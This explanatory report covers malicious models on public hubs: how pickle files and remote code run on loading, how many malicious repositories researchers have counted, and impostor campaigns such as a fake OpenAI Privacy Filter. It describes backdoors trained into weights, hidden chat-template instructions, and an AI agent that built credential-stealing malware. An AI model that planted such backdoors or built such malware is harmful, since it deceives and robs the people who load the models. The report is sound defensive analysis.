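# Malicious and hijacked models on public model hubs, and how far they spread

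## What is a model hub, and how can loading a model run someone else's code?

A model hub is a public website from which people and programs can download machine-learning models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counts more than two million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Most developers lack the money and hardware to train a model from scratch, so they take someone else's and use it unchanged or train it a little further on their own data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports billions of downloads a month from such hubs, some of them through private mirrors inside companies. Models also circulate through Ollama, Kaggle, ModelScope and the catalogues of the large cloud providers.

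Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face. A developer writes the model's name into a program, which then downloads the files automatically, often on a server where nobody ever opens the model's web page. Some attackers hide code in a model's files. Others publish copies under names that resemble well-known ones, or register a publisher's name after its owner has given it up, so that the old address serves the attacker's files. In each case, a machine loads files from the attacker, and the damage depends on what loading involves.

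### What a repository holds

Each model on a hub has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. To run the model, a program has to arrange the weights into layers and carry out the arithmetic, so it needs to know the model's design, such as the number of layers. A settings file supplies this information. When Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models, saves a model, it writes the weights to `model.safetensors` and the settings to `config.json` in the same folder, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

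Most repositories also have a README page that describes the model, along with files for the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. A model made for conversation comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Some repositories include Python files. Older repositories often keep their weights in `pytorch_model.bin`, which is a pickle file, the format that causes most of the problems described below.

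A repository's address has the form Author/ModelName, as in google/gemma-7b. The part before the slash, called the namespace, is the publisher's name on the hub and the only part of the address that links the files to a publisher. The address does not record who controlled the namespace when a developer copied the address into a program.

Hugging Face keeps repositories under git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. Every saved change creates a revision, identified by a unique commit hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. A branch name such as `main` is a label that moves to the newest revision whenever the publisher uploads something. A program may request a branch, a tag or a commit hash, and the *Transformers documentation* gives `main` as the default for programs that specify none of them.

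### From a name to a running model

When a program calls the Transformers function `from_pretrained` with the name google/gemma-7b, the library first looks up the name on the hub. For each file it needs, it receives the current commit hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents and its download location, according to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*.

Next it downloads the files into a cache, a folder on the local disk, so that it doesn't have to download them again. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the library stores each file once, under a name derived from a hash of its contents. Each revision has its own folder of links to its files, and a one-line text file records which commit hash `main` pointed to at the last download. Transformers shares this layout with Diffusers (for image models), vLLM (for serving language models to many users) and llama.cpp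 (a popular program for running models on a personal computer).

On a later call, the library reuses the files it has already downloaded. But if the publisher has updated a file and the program requests the latest version, the library downloads the new one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. A program that gives only a model's name can therefore pick up a different file after the namespace's owner uploads one, without any change on the user's side. A developer can prevent this by pinning, which means giving the full commit hash of one revision. The hashes let the library tell one version of a file from another, but they don't show that a file is safe, because a malicious file also has a valid hash.

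In the last step, loading, the library reads `config.json`, picks the Python class that implements the model's design, builds the model with random weights and then replaces them with the downloaded ones. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes this sequence and adds that the library loads weights in the safetensors format when the repository has them. The earlier steps only copy files to disk, but loading can run the publisher's code, either because the weights file is a pickle or because the class that builds the model comes from the repository.

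### Why a pickle can call any function

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the leading library for building models, adopted it for weights. A pickle looks like a data file but works as a program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a sequence of instructions for a "pickle machine". The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and a memo, where it can store objects for later. It runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded object.

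The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and most of its instructions just push a number or a piece of text onto the stack. The danger comes from two instructions, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL takes the names of a Python module and an object inside it, imports the object and pushes it onto the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

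These instructions have a legitimate use. Pickle has built-in ways to save numbers, text and lists, but not the thousands of object types that programmers invent. The author of such a type can therefore supply a function that rebuilds the object, and the pickle stores that function's name and arguments. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose weight objects register a function that reads numbers from a file. When somebody loads the pickle, the machine calls this function to get the weights back. The machine cannot tell a rebuilding function from any other, so it imports and calls whatever function the pickle names.

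A pickle can run code written by its author, even though it stores only the names of functions and can call only those already on the machine that loads it. This is possible because Python includes a function, `exec`, that runs text as Python code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file that contains an ordinary line of text as its data. A few instructions added before the data print a message when the file is loaded. Slightly simplified, the machine does the following:

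| Step | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports the function `exec` | `exec` |
| 2 | Pushes a line of Python code, as text, in the form of an argument | `exec`, the text |
| 3 | Calls `exec` on the text, and the message appears on the screen | an empty result |
| 4 | Pushes the ordinary data | an empty result, the data |
| 5 | Stops and returns the top item | |

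The program that loaded the file receives the same data it would have received without the added line. If that line had copied a password instead of printing a message, the loaded data would not have revealed it.

An attacker may not need the call in step 3. Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, so GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, as the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Never a dill moment* (2021).

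This behavior is by design and has long been known. Early versions of Python checked whether a function had been marked as safe before a pickle could call it. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3, and comments in the source code describe abandoning "any pretense" that loading a stranger's pickle might be safe. The reference page for Python's *pickle* module now opens with a warning to load only trusted data. It also shows how to restrict the loader to a short list of permitted functions, and PyTorch has since made such a restricted loader its default.

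Even so, pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found that 44.9% contained a pickle. Repositories that offered weights only as pickle, including 29 of the hundred most downloaded models, accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors accounted for another 1.7 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of danger because Transformers would have loaded the safetensors copy in each case. The 400 million figure is a better measure of how many downloads left the user no alternative to pickle, though the shares may well have changed since.

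### What the safer formats leave out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle, and GGUF followed in August 2023 for people who run language models on their own computers. Both are safer than pickle because they restrict what a file can contain.

| Format | What it can carry | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Weights, nearly any other Python object, and calls to functions on the loading machine | Functions themselves, though it can carry code as text for `exec` |
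| Safetensors | Weights and a description of their layout | Settings, a chat template, or anything for the loader to execute |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer data and a chat template | Python objects or calls to Python functions |

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. Next come the header, written as structured text, and then the raw numbers, according to Hugging Face's description of the format. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that the format caps the header at 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory. The loader copies the numbers to the places the header indicates, and the format contains no instructions for it to do anything else.

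A loader can still contain mistakes that an attacker can exploit with a crafted file, so Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI paid for an outside review of safetensors before they promoted the format. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records that two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. The audit took only two person-weeks, and the format's design is a stronger reason for confidence because it gives an attacker very little to exploit.

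GGUF stores a model's weights and settings in a single file. According to the specification from ggml, the project behind the format, the file contains a short header, a list of named settings, a description of each block of weights and then the weights. A setting can be a number, a true-or-false value, a piece of text or a list of these, but there is no type for a function. The file gives the model's design as a single word, such as `llama`, and the program that opens the file must already contain the code for that design.

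A GGUF file can still contain a program in one of its text settings. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the default chat template is stored in the settings as a script in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates. Jinja2 is much more limited than Python, and the script runs when the application prepares a conversation for the model.

Other formats fall between these. Kellas and colleagues note that TorchScript and HDF5 files can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had done so.

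### Code that comes with the model

A repository can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. The Transformers library contains the code for many model designs, but a new design may need code that the library does not yet have. Hugging Face lets the publisher put that code, called remote code, in the repository as Python files beside the weights.

The library finds the publisher's code through the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. Normally the library answers a general request, such as "give me the model", with a class from its own collection, but `auto_map` links that request to a class in the publisher's Python files. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that the entry can name a repository as well as a class. The code can therefore be in a different repository from the weights, and a user who inspects only the weights' repository may not see it. Once the library has fetched the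 file, Python runs it like any other, without a stack machine or tricks with `exec`.

The library does not run remote code unless the program sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The documentation advises users to turn this setting on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read. It also recommends pinning, since the publisher could otherwise replace the code after the user has read it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes the same setting for image models.

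Whoever writes the program sets the switch, and that is often not the person who runs it. A developer may turn it on to get one unusual model working and leave it on. The setting then applies to every model that users load through the application, and they usually don't know it is on.

### Four ways of doing harm

Pickles and remote code both involve the first way a repository can do harm, which is by running code when a model is loaded. This is the most direct way, because the payload can do whatever the program that loaded it can do, including opening network connections and reading files that contain passwords and access keys. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face containing code that collects system details, steals credentials, or opens a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. With an unrestricted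 loader, a pickle's code runs without anyone doing more than starting the program, while remote code runs only if somebody has set the switch, perhaps a different person years earlier.

Some payloads run when the model is first used, rather than when it is loaded. Nguyen and colleagues worked with a database of models that a scanner had flagged as unsafe, and one of the database's categories covers operations that run at this point. The difference hardly matters to the user, since people load models in order to use them.

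A repository can also contain a script that the user is told to run, which the README might present as an installer or a quick-start program. `from_pretrained` never touches this script, so safetensors and restricted loaders don't protect against it. This is the one route that always needs a new action from a person, or from a coding agent following the README for them, which makes it slower than a poisoned pickle. But the attacker only needs to write a README that people believe, and doesn't need to know anything about file formats.

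Instructions in the chat template take effect without any such step. The template turns the user's words into the text the model receives. It could add an instruction to answer every question in French, and the user would see the French answers but not the instruction. Templates can also test conditions, so the instruction could appear only in conversations that mention a certain subject. If the application properly restricts the template language, the template cannot open files or reach the network. It can still affect the model's answers, which matters most where software acts on them. Researchers have begun to demonstrate attacks of this kind.

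The last way is to train behaviour into the weights. Someone can train a model further so that it behaves normally on nearly all inputs but differently when a particular phrase appears. The weights file still contains only numbers, with no malicious code, so using safetensors doesn't prevent this. Reading all of the repository's code won't reveal the behaviour either, because it appears only when the model runs on the right input, which can happen through ordinary use.

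Nguyen and colleagues describe a related attack, the architectural backdoor, in which the attacker changes the model's computation but not its weights. A certain input then triggers a false output, much as with trained behaviour, but an inspector can at least look for the change in the description of the computation. The attack needs either a file format that stores this description, such as SavedModel, or remote code. A safetensors file doesn't store the description, so it can't contain this kind of backdoor.

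Weights and templates can make a model give false answers, leak information from its input or recommend an unsafe command. Unlike code that runs when the model is loaded, they cannot execute the command. A person or program has to act on the model's output for the command to run.

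## How many malicious models have been found on public hubs?

Published counts of dangerous models range from two to more than 50,000, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some read the code inside a model and judged whether it would harm whoever loaded it, while others used a scanner to list every model containing a function that an attacker could misuse. Almost all of them looked for code that runs when a program loads or uses a model file, so the totals include few malicious chat-template instructions or backdoors trained into the weights.

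The counts also come almost entirely from Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen hubs in July 2024 and found that Hugging Face hosted 752,269 models, about nine-tenths of the total. Spark NLP was second with 41,346, and Kaggle and ModelScope had fewer than 6,000 each.

### From a hundred models to ten

In early 2024 JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning program components, was checking every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", after removing false positives. About 95% were PyTorch models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The rest used Keras, another library whose files can carry code.

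However, JFrog writes later in the same post that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters (who earn rewards for reporting security flaws) trying to show that they could run code. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. Goodin's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), in Ars Technica, puts the number of "truly malicious" models at ten, a tenth of the headline figure.

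Even those ten are hard to judge. The best documented, goober2, came from a new user called baller423. Loading its pickle opened a reverse shell to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests the uploader may have been a researcher. After that repository disappeared, JFrog found the same code with different addresses under another account, star23, where one model's page warned people not to download it. Users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

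JFrog then set up a decoy machine with fake passwords and let it connect to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. JFrog still classed the model as malicious, reasoning that security researchers should not publish a working exploit that connects to a real address. That seems the right test for counting malicious models, because anyone who loads such a file gives a stranger a command line on their machine, whatever the stranger intended.

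### The academic scan

Zhao and colleagues searched more systematically. They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets.

MalHug first searched for functions that can run commands, open network connections or read files. It then extracted the suspicious code without running it and traced how data moved through the code. Code that reads a computer's settings may be harmless, for example, but it is more suspicious if it also sends them to an outside server. The tool also compared the code with known attack patterns, and researchers reviewed the results by hand.

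The study found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or one of its variants, and 15 hid code in a Keras Lambda layer, which lets a publisher insert a custom function into a model. The study also found nine malicious scripts among the 6,578 datasets that came with a loading script. At the time, Hugging Face's datasets library ran such scripts by default.

Zhao and colleagues include proofs of concept among the behaviors they found in the 91 models, so not all of the models are attacks. The models also came from fewer than 91 attackers, since the star23 account alone had uploaded ten. The count is still easier to trust than most because the team published the malicious files, which lets other researchers check the classification.

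They also saw malicious uploads rise over time, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. Part of that rise could be an artifact, because older malicious models had more time to be reported and removed before the study, and the models they found dated back as far as March 2022. Those removals would make recent months look worse even if attackers had been equally active throughout.

### Later counts and much larger totals

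In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two more malicious models, under the name nullifAI. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that both abused pickle to open a reverse shell. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) says the payload first checked whether it was running on Windows, Linux or a Mac-type system and chose its method accordingly. Working payloads were still reaching the hub a year after JFrog's report, but two cases don't show how common they were.

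The largest totals come from Protect AI, a security company whose scanner, Guardian, checks files on Hugging Face. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, under 1%. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and recorded 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The flagged models averaged nearly seven issues each, so the 352,000 figure shouldn't be read as a count of models. They amounted to about 3.7% of the repositories.

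Nguyen and colleagues took their list of unsafe models from Protect AI's public Insights database, which contained 16,977 model names by January 2026. That is about a third of the total flagged in April, but the April total included issues that were only suspicious, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gathered published vulnerability reports. A stricter threshold for publication could account for much of the difference, so the lower count does not show that the other models had disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues call the models "vulnerable" and do not claim that somebody sabotaged each one.

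JFrog's later figures are much smaller. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), JFrog reported that malicious models increased 6.5-fold in 2024, when users added more than a million models and datasets to the hub. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reported 495 malicious models with live payloads, and 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025.

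The table compares the main counts. Each share is a count divided by a total, and two of the shares depend on which total is used.

| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Models | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Early 2024 | Models with code-running payloads, including tests | About 100 | No exact total |
| Zhao and colleagues | July 2024 | Malicious models after manual review, including some tests | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
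| Help Net Security, on nullifAI | February 2025 | Individual malicious models | 2 | None |
| Protect AI | April 2025 | Models with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | January 2026 | Models in the Insights database | 16,977 | About 1 in 100 |
| JFrog | Published May 2026 | Models with live malicious payloads | 495 | 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 4,000 |

In the last row, the higher share is 495 out of the 1.4 million models added in 2025, assuming all 495 were added that year. The lower share is 495 out of the roughly two million models on the whole hub.

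### Why most flagged models are harmless

A scanner may flag a model because the file can run code, even if that code is harmless. For example, Zhao and colleagues found 72 Keras Lambda layers but classed only 15 models as malicious for using one. They also flagged TensorFlow models with operations that read or write files, without examining them further, and acknowledge that this could produce false alarms.

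Many other warnings come from a function's name. Zhao and colleagues' list of suspicious functions included `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function, but programmers use it constantly. It accounted for 3,775 of the suspicious uses in models, and the team found no attack when they checked what each one fetched. Almost all the warnings in pickles came from `getattr`. If the team had relied on the list alone, they would have reported thousands of models as dangerous.

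Popular models can carry such warnings for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues cite lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database lists it for a pickle file that could run arbitrary code when loaded. The listing is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the publisher planted malicious code.

More recently, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files examined. It labeled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. About a third were therefore labeled "caution", although they came from popular repositories whose publishers included NVIDIA. The most popular of the 21 "unsafe" models had about 600,000 downloads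 a month. When Qin and colleagues tested scanners on files labeled "unsafe", the researchers assumed all of these files were harmless and counted every alarm as a false alarm.

Researchers' tests also inflate the totals, because these files do contain a planted payload. JFrog says that its team uploaded a test model under the account name MustEr to show that Hugging Face's scan would miss it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with suspicious code from a model under the same account, so one company's test can become an example in another team's research. Hugging Face directs users to the repository mcpotato/42-eicar-street to see its warnings in action. The name refers to the EICAR file, a harmless file that people use to test antivirus software.

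Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner's alerts can be mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches every malicious one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,100 models, and only one in a hundred of those will be malicious. Real scanners can do considerably worse. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless models in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. JFrog, which sells a product that promises fewer false alarms, warns that too many of them can lead security teams to ignore real ones.

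The published totals fit this pattern. Even if Protect AI flagged all 400 of the models that JFrog found malicious, they would make up less than 1% of the 51,700 models it flagged, so both companies could be right.

### What the payloads did

Only JFrog's 2024 set has a published breakdown by share, and it is rough. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of the payloads opened a reverse shell and about 50% were "object hijacking", a label too vague to separate a test from an attack. The reverse shell category is clearer, but 20% of a hundred models is about twenty, twice the number that Goodin describes as truly malicious, so JFrog must have regarded some of the reverse shells as tests too.

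Zhao and colleagues group most of the code they found under remote control, theft of sensitive information and proofs of concept. The ten star23 models fall under remote control. They were labeled "for research use", but their reverse shells made working connections to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Zhao and colleagues suspect the uploader used intermediate servers to hide their real location.

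The clearest thefts in that study came from dataset repositories. A script in Besthpz/best closed the Chrome browser, decrypted its saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to an outside server. Another, in Yash2998db/stan_small, sent out the user's name, details of the operating system, and a list of running programs. An attacker could use this information to identify the kind of machine and prepare a later attack. The same kind of code in a model could steal such data from a developer who loads it.

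The security company Rapid7 describes a case that looks much less like research. A single account uploaded PyTorch files that appeared to be ordinary models but installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker keep controlling a computer. A trojan can stay on the computer after the model has finished loading, whereas a reverse shell may end when the connection drops, as it did on JFrog's decoy machine.

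JFrog says the payloads in the 495 models in its 2026 report include reverse shells, the collection of passwords and keys, and the execution of system commands. Executing system commands could mean almost anything, from opening a calculator to deleting files. JFrog describes all 495 payloads as live, which distinguishes them from files that a scanner flagged only for their format, but a live payload may still have been written only as a demonstration.

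### Models that escape the counts

One gap in the published totals is malicious repositories that were deleted before anyone scanned them. Such a repository may have reached users even if it was online for only a few hours. JFrog recorded goober2 because it was checking new uploads as they arrived, but a scan that began a month later would have found nothing under that name. The 91 models in Zhao and colleagues' study are only those that stayed online long enough for the team to copy them.

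Access restrictions hide other malicious models from these counts. Guardian scans only public repositories, according to Hugging Face, so Protect AI's totals exclude private ones. Zhao and colleagues left out about 55,000 models, 7% of those they listed, because the publishers restricted access. Strangers can't download a private model, which limits the harm it can do. Restricted models are a bigger concern because a publisher can advertise one openly and grant access to anyone who asks.

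The largest gap is probably in the kinds of payload people look for. MalHug inspected model files and dataset scripts, but not the Python files that a model repository can supply as remote code, or scripts that users run by following a README. Zhao and colleagues also rated GGUF and safetensors as safe from code injection. That is reasonable for code that runs during loading, but it means a harmful chat template or a trained backdoor could not appear among the 91.

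Scanners also give conflicting results for the files they do inspect. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 (40%) of the 3,354 models in Protect AI's earlier search as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues saw no attempt to disguise code from their analysis but couldn't rule it out, and well-disguised code is less likely to be counted. Scan results can also become outdated when a publisher updates a model. Protect AI had found an average of more than three versions per repository by April 2025, and a clean result for one version may not hold for the next.

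### How large is the malicious share?

The evidence supports a range of roughly 1 to 40 malicious repositories in every 100,000 on Hugging Face, or 0.001% to 0.04%. The low end is JFrog's ten "truly malicious" models divided by the hub's size in July 2024. It is a little too low, since the hub was smaller when JFrog made its count. The high end is JFrog's figure of 400 models in a million. Zhao and colleagues' result of about 13 in 100,000 falls between the two, as does JFrog's count of 495 models, which works out to 25 to 35 in 100,000. On a hub with two million models, the range would mean 20 to 800 malicious repositories.

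These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The lowest estimate relies on a journalist's account of one company's judgment about what uploaders intended. The highest was reported second-hand and probably includes some demonstrations. Three of the four estimates come from JFrog, which has a commercial interest in the size of the threat. Zhao and colleagues' count is the most reliable, but it is more than two years old and covers only a few file types.

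The range also covers only the malicious models that people have found. The true share could be higher than Protect AI's 3.7%, because that figure leaves out payloads the scanner cannot recognize. None of these scans would detect backdoors trained into a model's weights, so the number of undiscovered models with such backdoors could be large or zero.

The share of repositories that are malicious differs from the chance that a particular download is malicious, because people download some models millions of times and others hardly ever. Most of the confirmed cases came from obscure accounts, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that "unsafe" labels on popular new models are mostly false alarms. An ordinary download is therefore probably safer than a repository picked at random, unless an attacker has made a malicious model popular.

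## How do impostor repositories get downloaded?

In May 2026 a malicious copy of an OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. The attacker used typosquatting, publishing under a name or description close to a well-known one so that people mistake the copy for the original. The case drew wide attention because the copy appeared to have hundreds of thousands of downloads, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people it harmed.

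### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in late April 2026 at openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that finds and removes personal information in text. Somebody then created Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Only the namespace differed from the original, so the address contained no misspelling, even though this tactic is called typosquatting.

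The security company HiddenLayer found the impostor repository on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes the model, almost word for word. The copied card linked to OpenAI's own PDF and differed from the original in one place, where it told users to download the whole repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

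In under 18 hours, the repository got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and rose to the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer published its first warning while the repository was still trending. Hugging Face's security team confirmed that the repository broke the site's terms of service and removed it. HiddenLayer may not have been the first to notice the malware. TokenFeed's *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead* credits a Reddit user with identifying it and reporting it to Hugging Face and Microsoft, but doesn't say when.

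### What the script did

`loader.py` first created a dummy model, generated fake data and printed fake training output, so a user watching the screen would see roughly what they expected. A function presented as a file integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the repository.

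The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, to ignore the next file. The script then downloaded that file and ran it through a scheduled task disguised as the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser. On Linux and macOS the hidden command failed without an error message, so the malware affected only Windows users.

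The last file was an infostealer, a program that copies valuable data and sends it to the attacker. It took browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots, and files from programs that connect to other machines. A stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step. The launcher left nothing behind to restart the malware after a reboot, but one run was enough to steal the data. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

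HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, anthfu, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. Their names suggested versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and five of the six names included "GGUF", a safer file format. The format didn't protect users because the malicious script was a separate file. The attacker had uploaded all six repositories on 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer's warning.

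It is unclear who was behind the operation. One of its servers had also distributed a program connected to an earlier attack on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News links that attack to ValleyRAT, a remote access trojan that researchers attribute to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked" and thinks they are likely part of a broader operation against open-source software. The shared server is weak evidence of a link, since different criminals can use the same server.

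### How many people ran it?

Nobody has published a count of victims, and the 244,000 downloads are a poor substitute for one. HiddenLayer's first warning described the downloads as "likely artificially inflated", which the company changed to "almost certainly" after examining the accounts that had liked the model. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people sometimes choose such names, but they are unlikely to make up 98.5% of the accounts that liked a model. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed anthfu.

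This is strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. The evidence about downloads is less direct, because HiddenLayer didn't publish a similar breakdown of where they came from, but their speed is suspicious. The repository averaged more than 13,500 downloads an hour, while the most popular "unsafe" model in Qin and colleagues' sample averaged about 830 an hour (600,000 a month). A place at the top of the trending list must have brought some real visitors, but nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many.

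A genuine download infected a computer only if the user also ran one of the scripts on Windows. Infosecurity Magazine and The Hacker News both reported HiddenLayer's doubts about the numbers, but Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers, which counts every download as a separate machine.

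The function `from_pretrained` runs a repository's Python files only if the model's settings point to them and the program allows remote code. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face Attack* wrongly states that any repository can include a `loader.py` that runs when a program calls this function. HiddenLayer does not describe the script running this way in this case, and its advice is for people who downloaded the repository and then executed a file from it. A server that fetched the model automatically would have stored the script without running it.

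The number of infected computers was therefore probably far below 244,000, but no published evidence narrows it further.

### Impostors that run when loaded

Other impostors don't depend on a user running a script. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that the company Pluto Security traced to September 2026. Seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories presented as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. The attacker targeted servers with graphics cards, where owners run models through programs such as Xinference and GPUStack. If the owner had allowed remote code, the payload ran before any weights loaded.

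The most downloaded of these repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's scans did not flag the repository.

That one repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned against counting each download as an infected server, and the attacker's income supports the warning. The main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download, which would be very little for mining on 32,000 servers with graphics cards. But the researchers did see nine computers, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had stepped in.

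Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov was writing, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

Impostors can also go almost unnoticed. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, that had 108 downloads in three days. It offered a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file in place of a language model. The file's size was good reason for suspicion, since even small language models take up hundreds of megabytes.

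In November 2026 JFrog found a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which an AI agent had built to steal passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the payload ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the campaign that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

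A familiar name may therefore attract few users by itself, which would help explain why an attacker would fake popularity. Two small cases can't establish a typical figure, though, and both repositories were online only briefly.

### How to make a repository look popular

*Learning From the Best* (2026) collected 2,669,509 public model repositories from Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. A developer can inspect only a tiny fraction of them, so download counts, likes and the trending list are a convenient way to choose. Researchers use these signals too, and *Learning From the Best* groups models by downloads and likes to study what makes them popular.

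Popularity is a reasonable sign of a model's quality but a weaker sign of its safety. If thousands of people have used a model that gives useless answers, somebody will probably have complained, but an infostealer can run without the user noticing anything wrong. Many users may also assume that somebody else has read the code. And a repository that is 18 hours old has had very little time to attract complaints, whatever its download count.

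These signals are also easy to fake. A like requires only an account and a click, and software can create accounts in bulk, as the names behind the 667 likes suggest. Downloads are even easier to fake, because a program can request the same files repeatedly and the hub counts automated requests too. A trending list favors recent activity, so a burst of fake likes can lift a new repository above established models with far larger totals. If fake likes did put Open-OSS/privacy-filter in first place, fewer than 700 accounts were enough.

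Once a repository is on the list, real users find it and add their own downloads. An outsider sees only the total and cannot separate the real downloads from the fake ones. Hugging Face could investigate further by checking which accounts and network addresses the activity came from.

Attackers also fake popularity on a much larger scale. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reports JFrog's finding that accounts on GitHub traded about 340,000 stars, which are similar to likes, among themselves. The same campaign used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are applications hosted on the site, to lead people looking for game cheats to an infostealer. The figures show that attackers can produce hundreds of thousands of fake endorsements, but not how many likes on Hugging Face are fake, because the stars were on GitHub and the targets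 were mostly gamers.

### How common are lookalike names?

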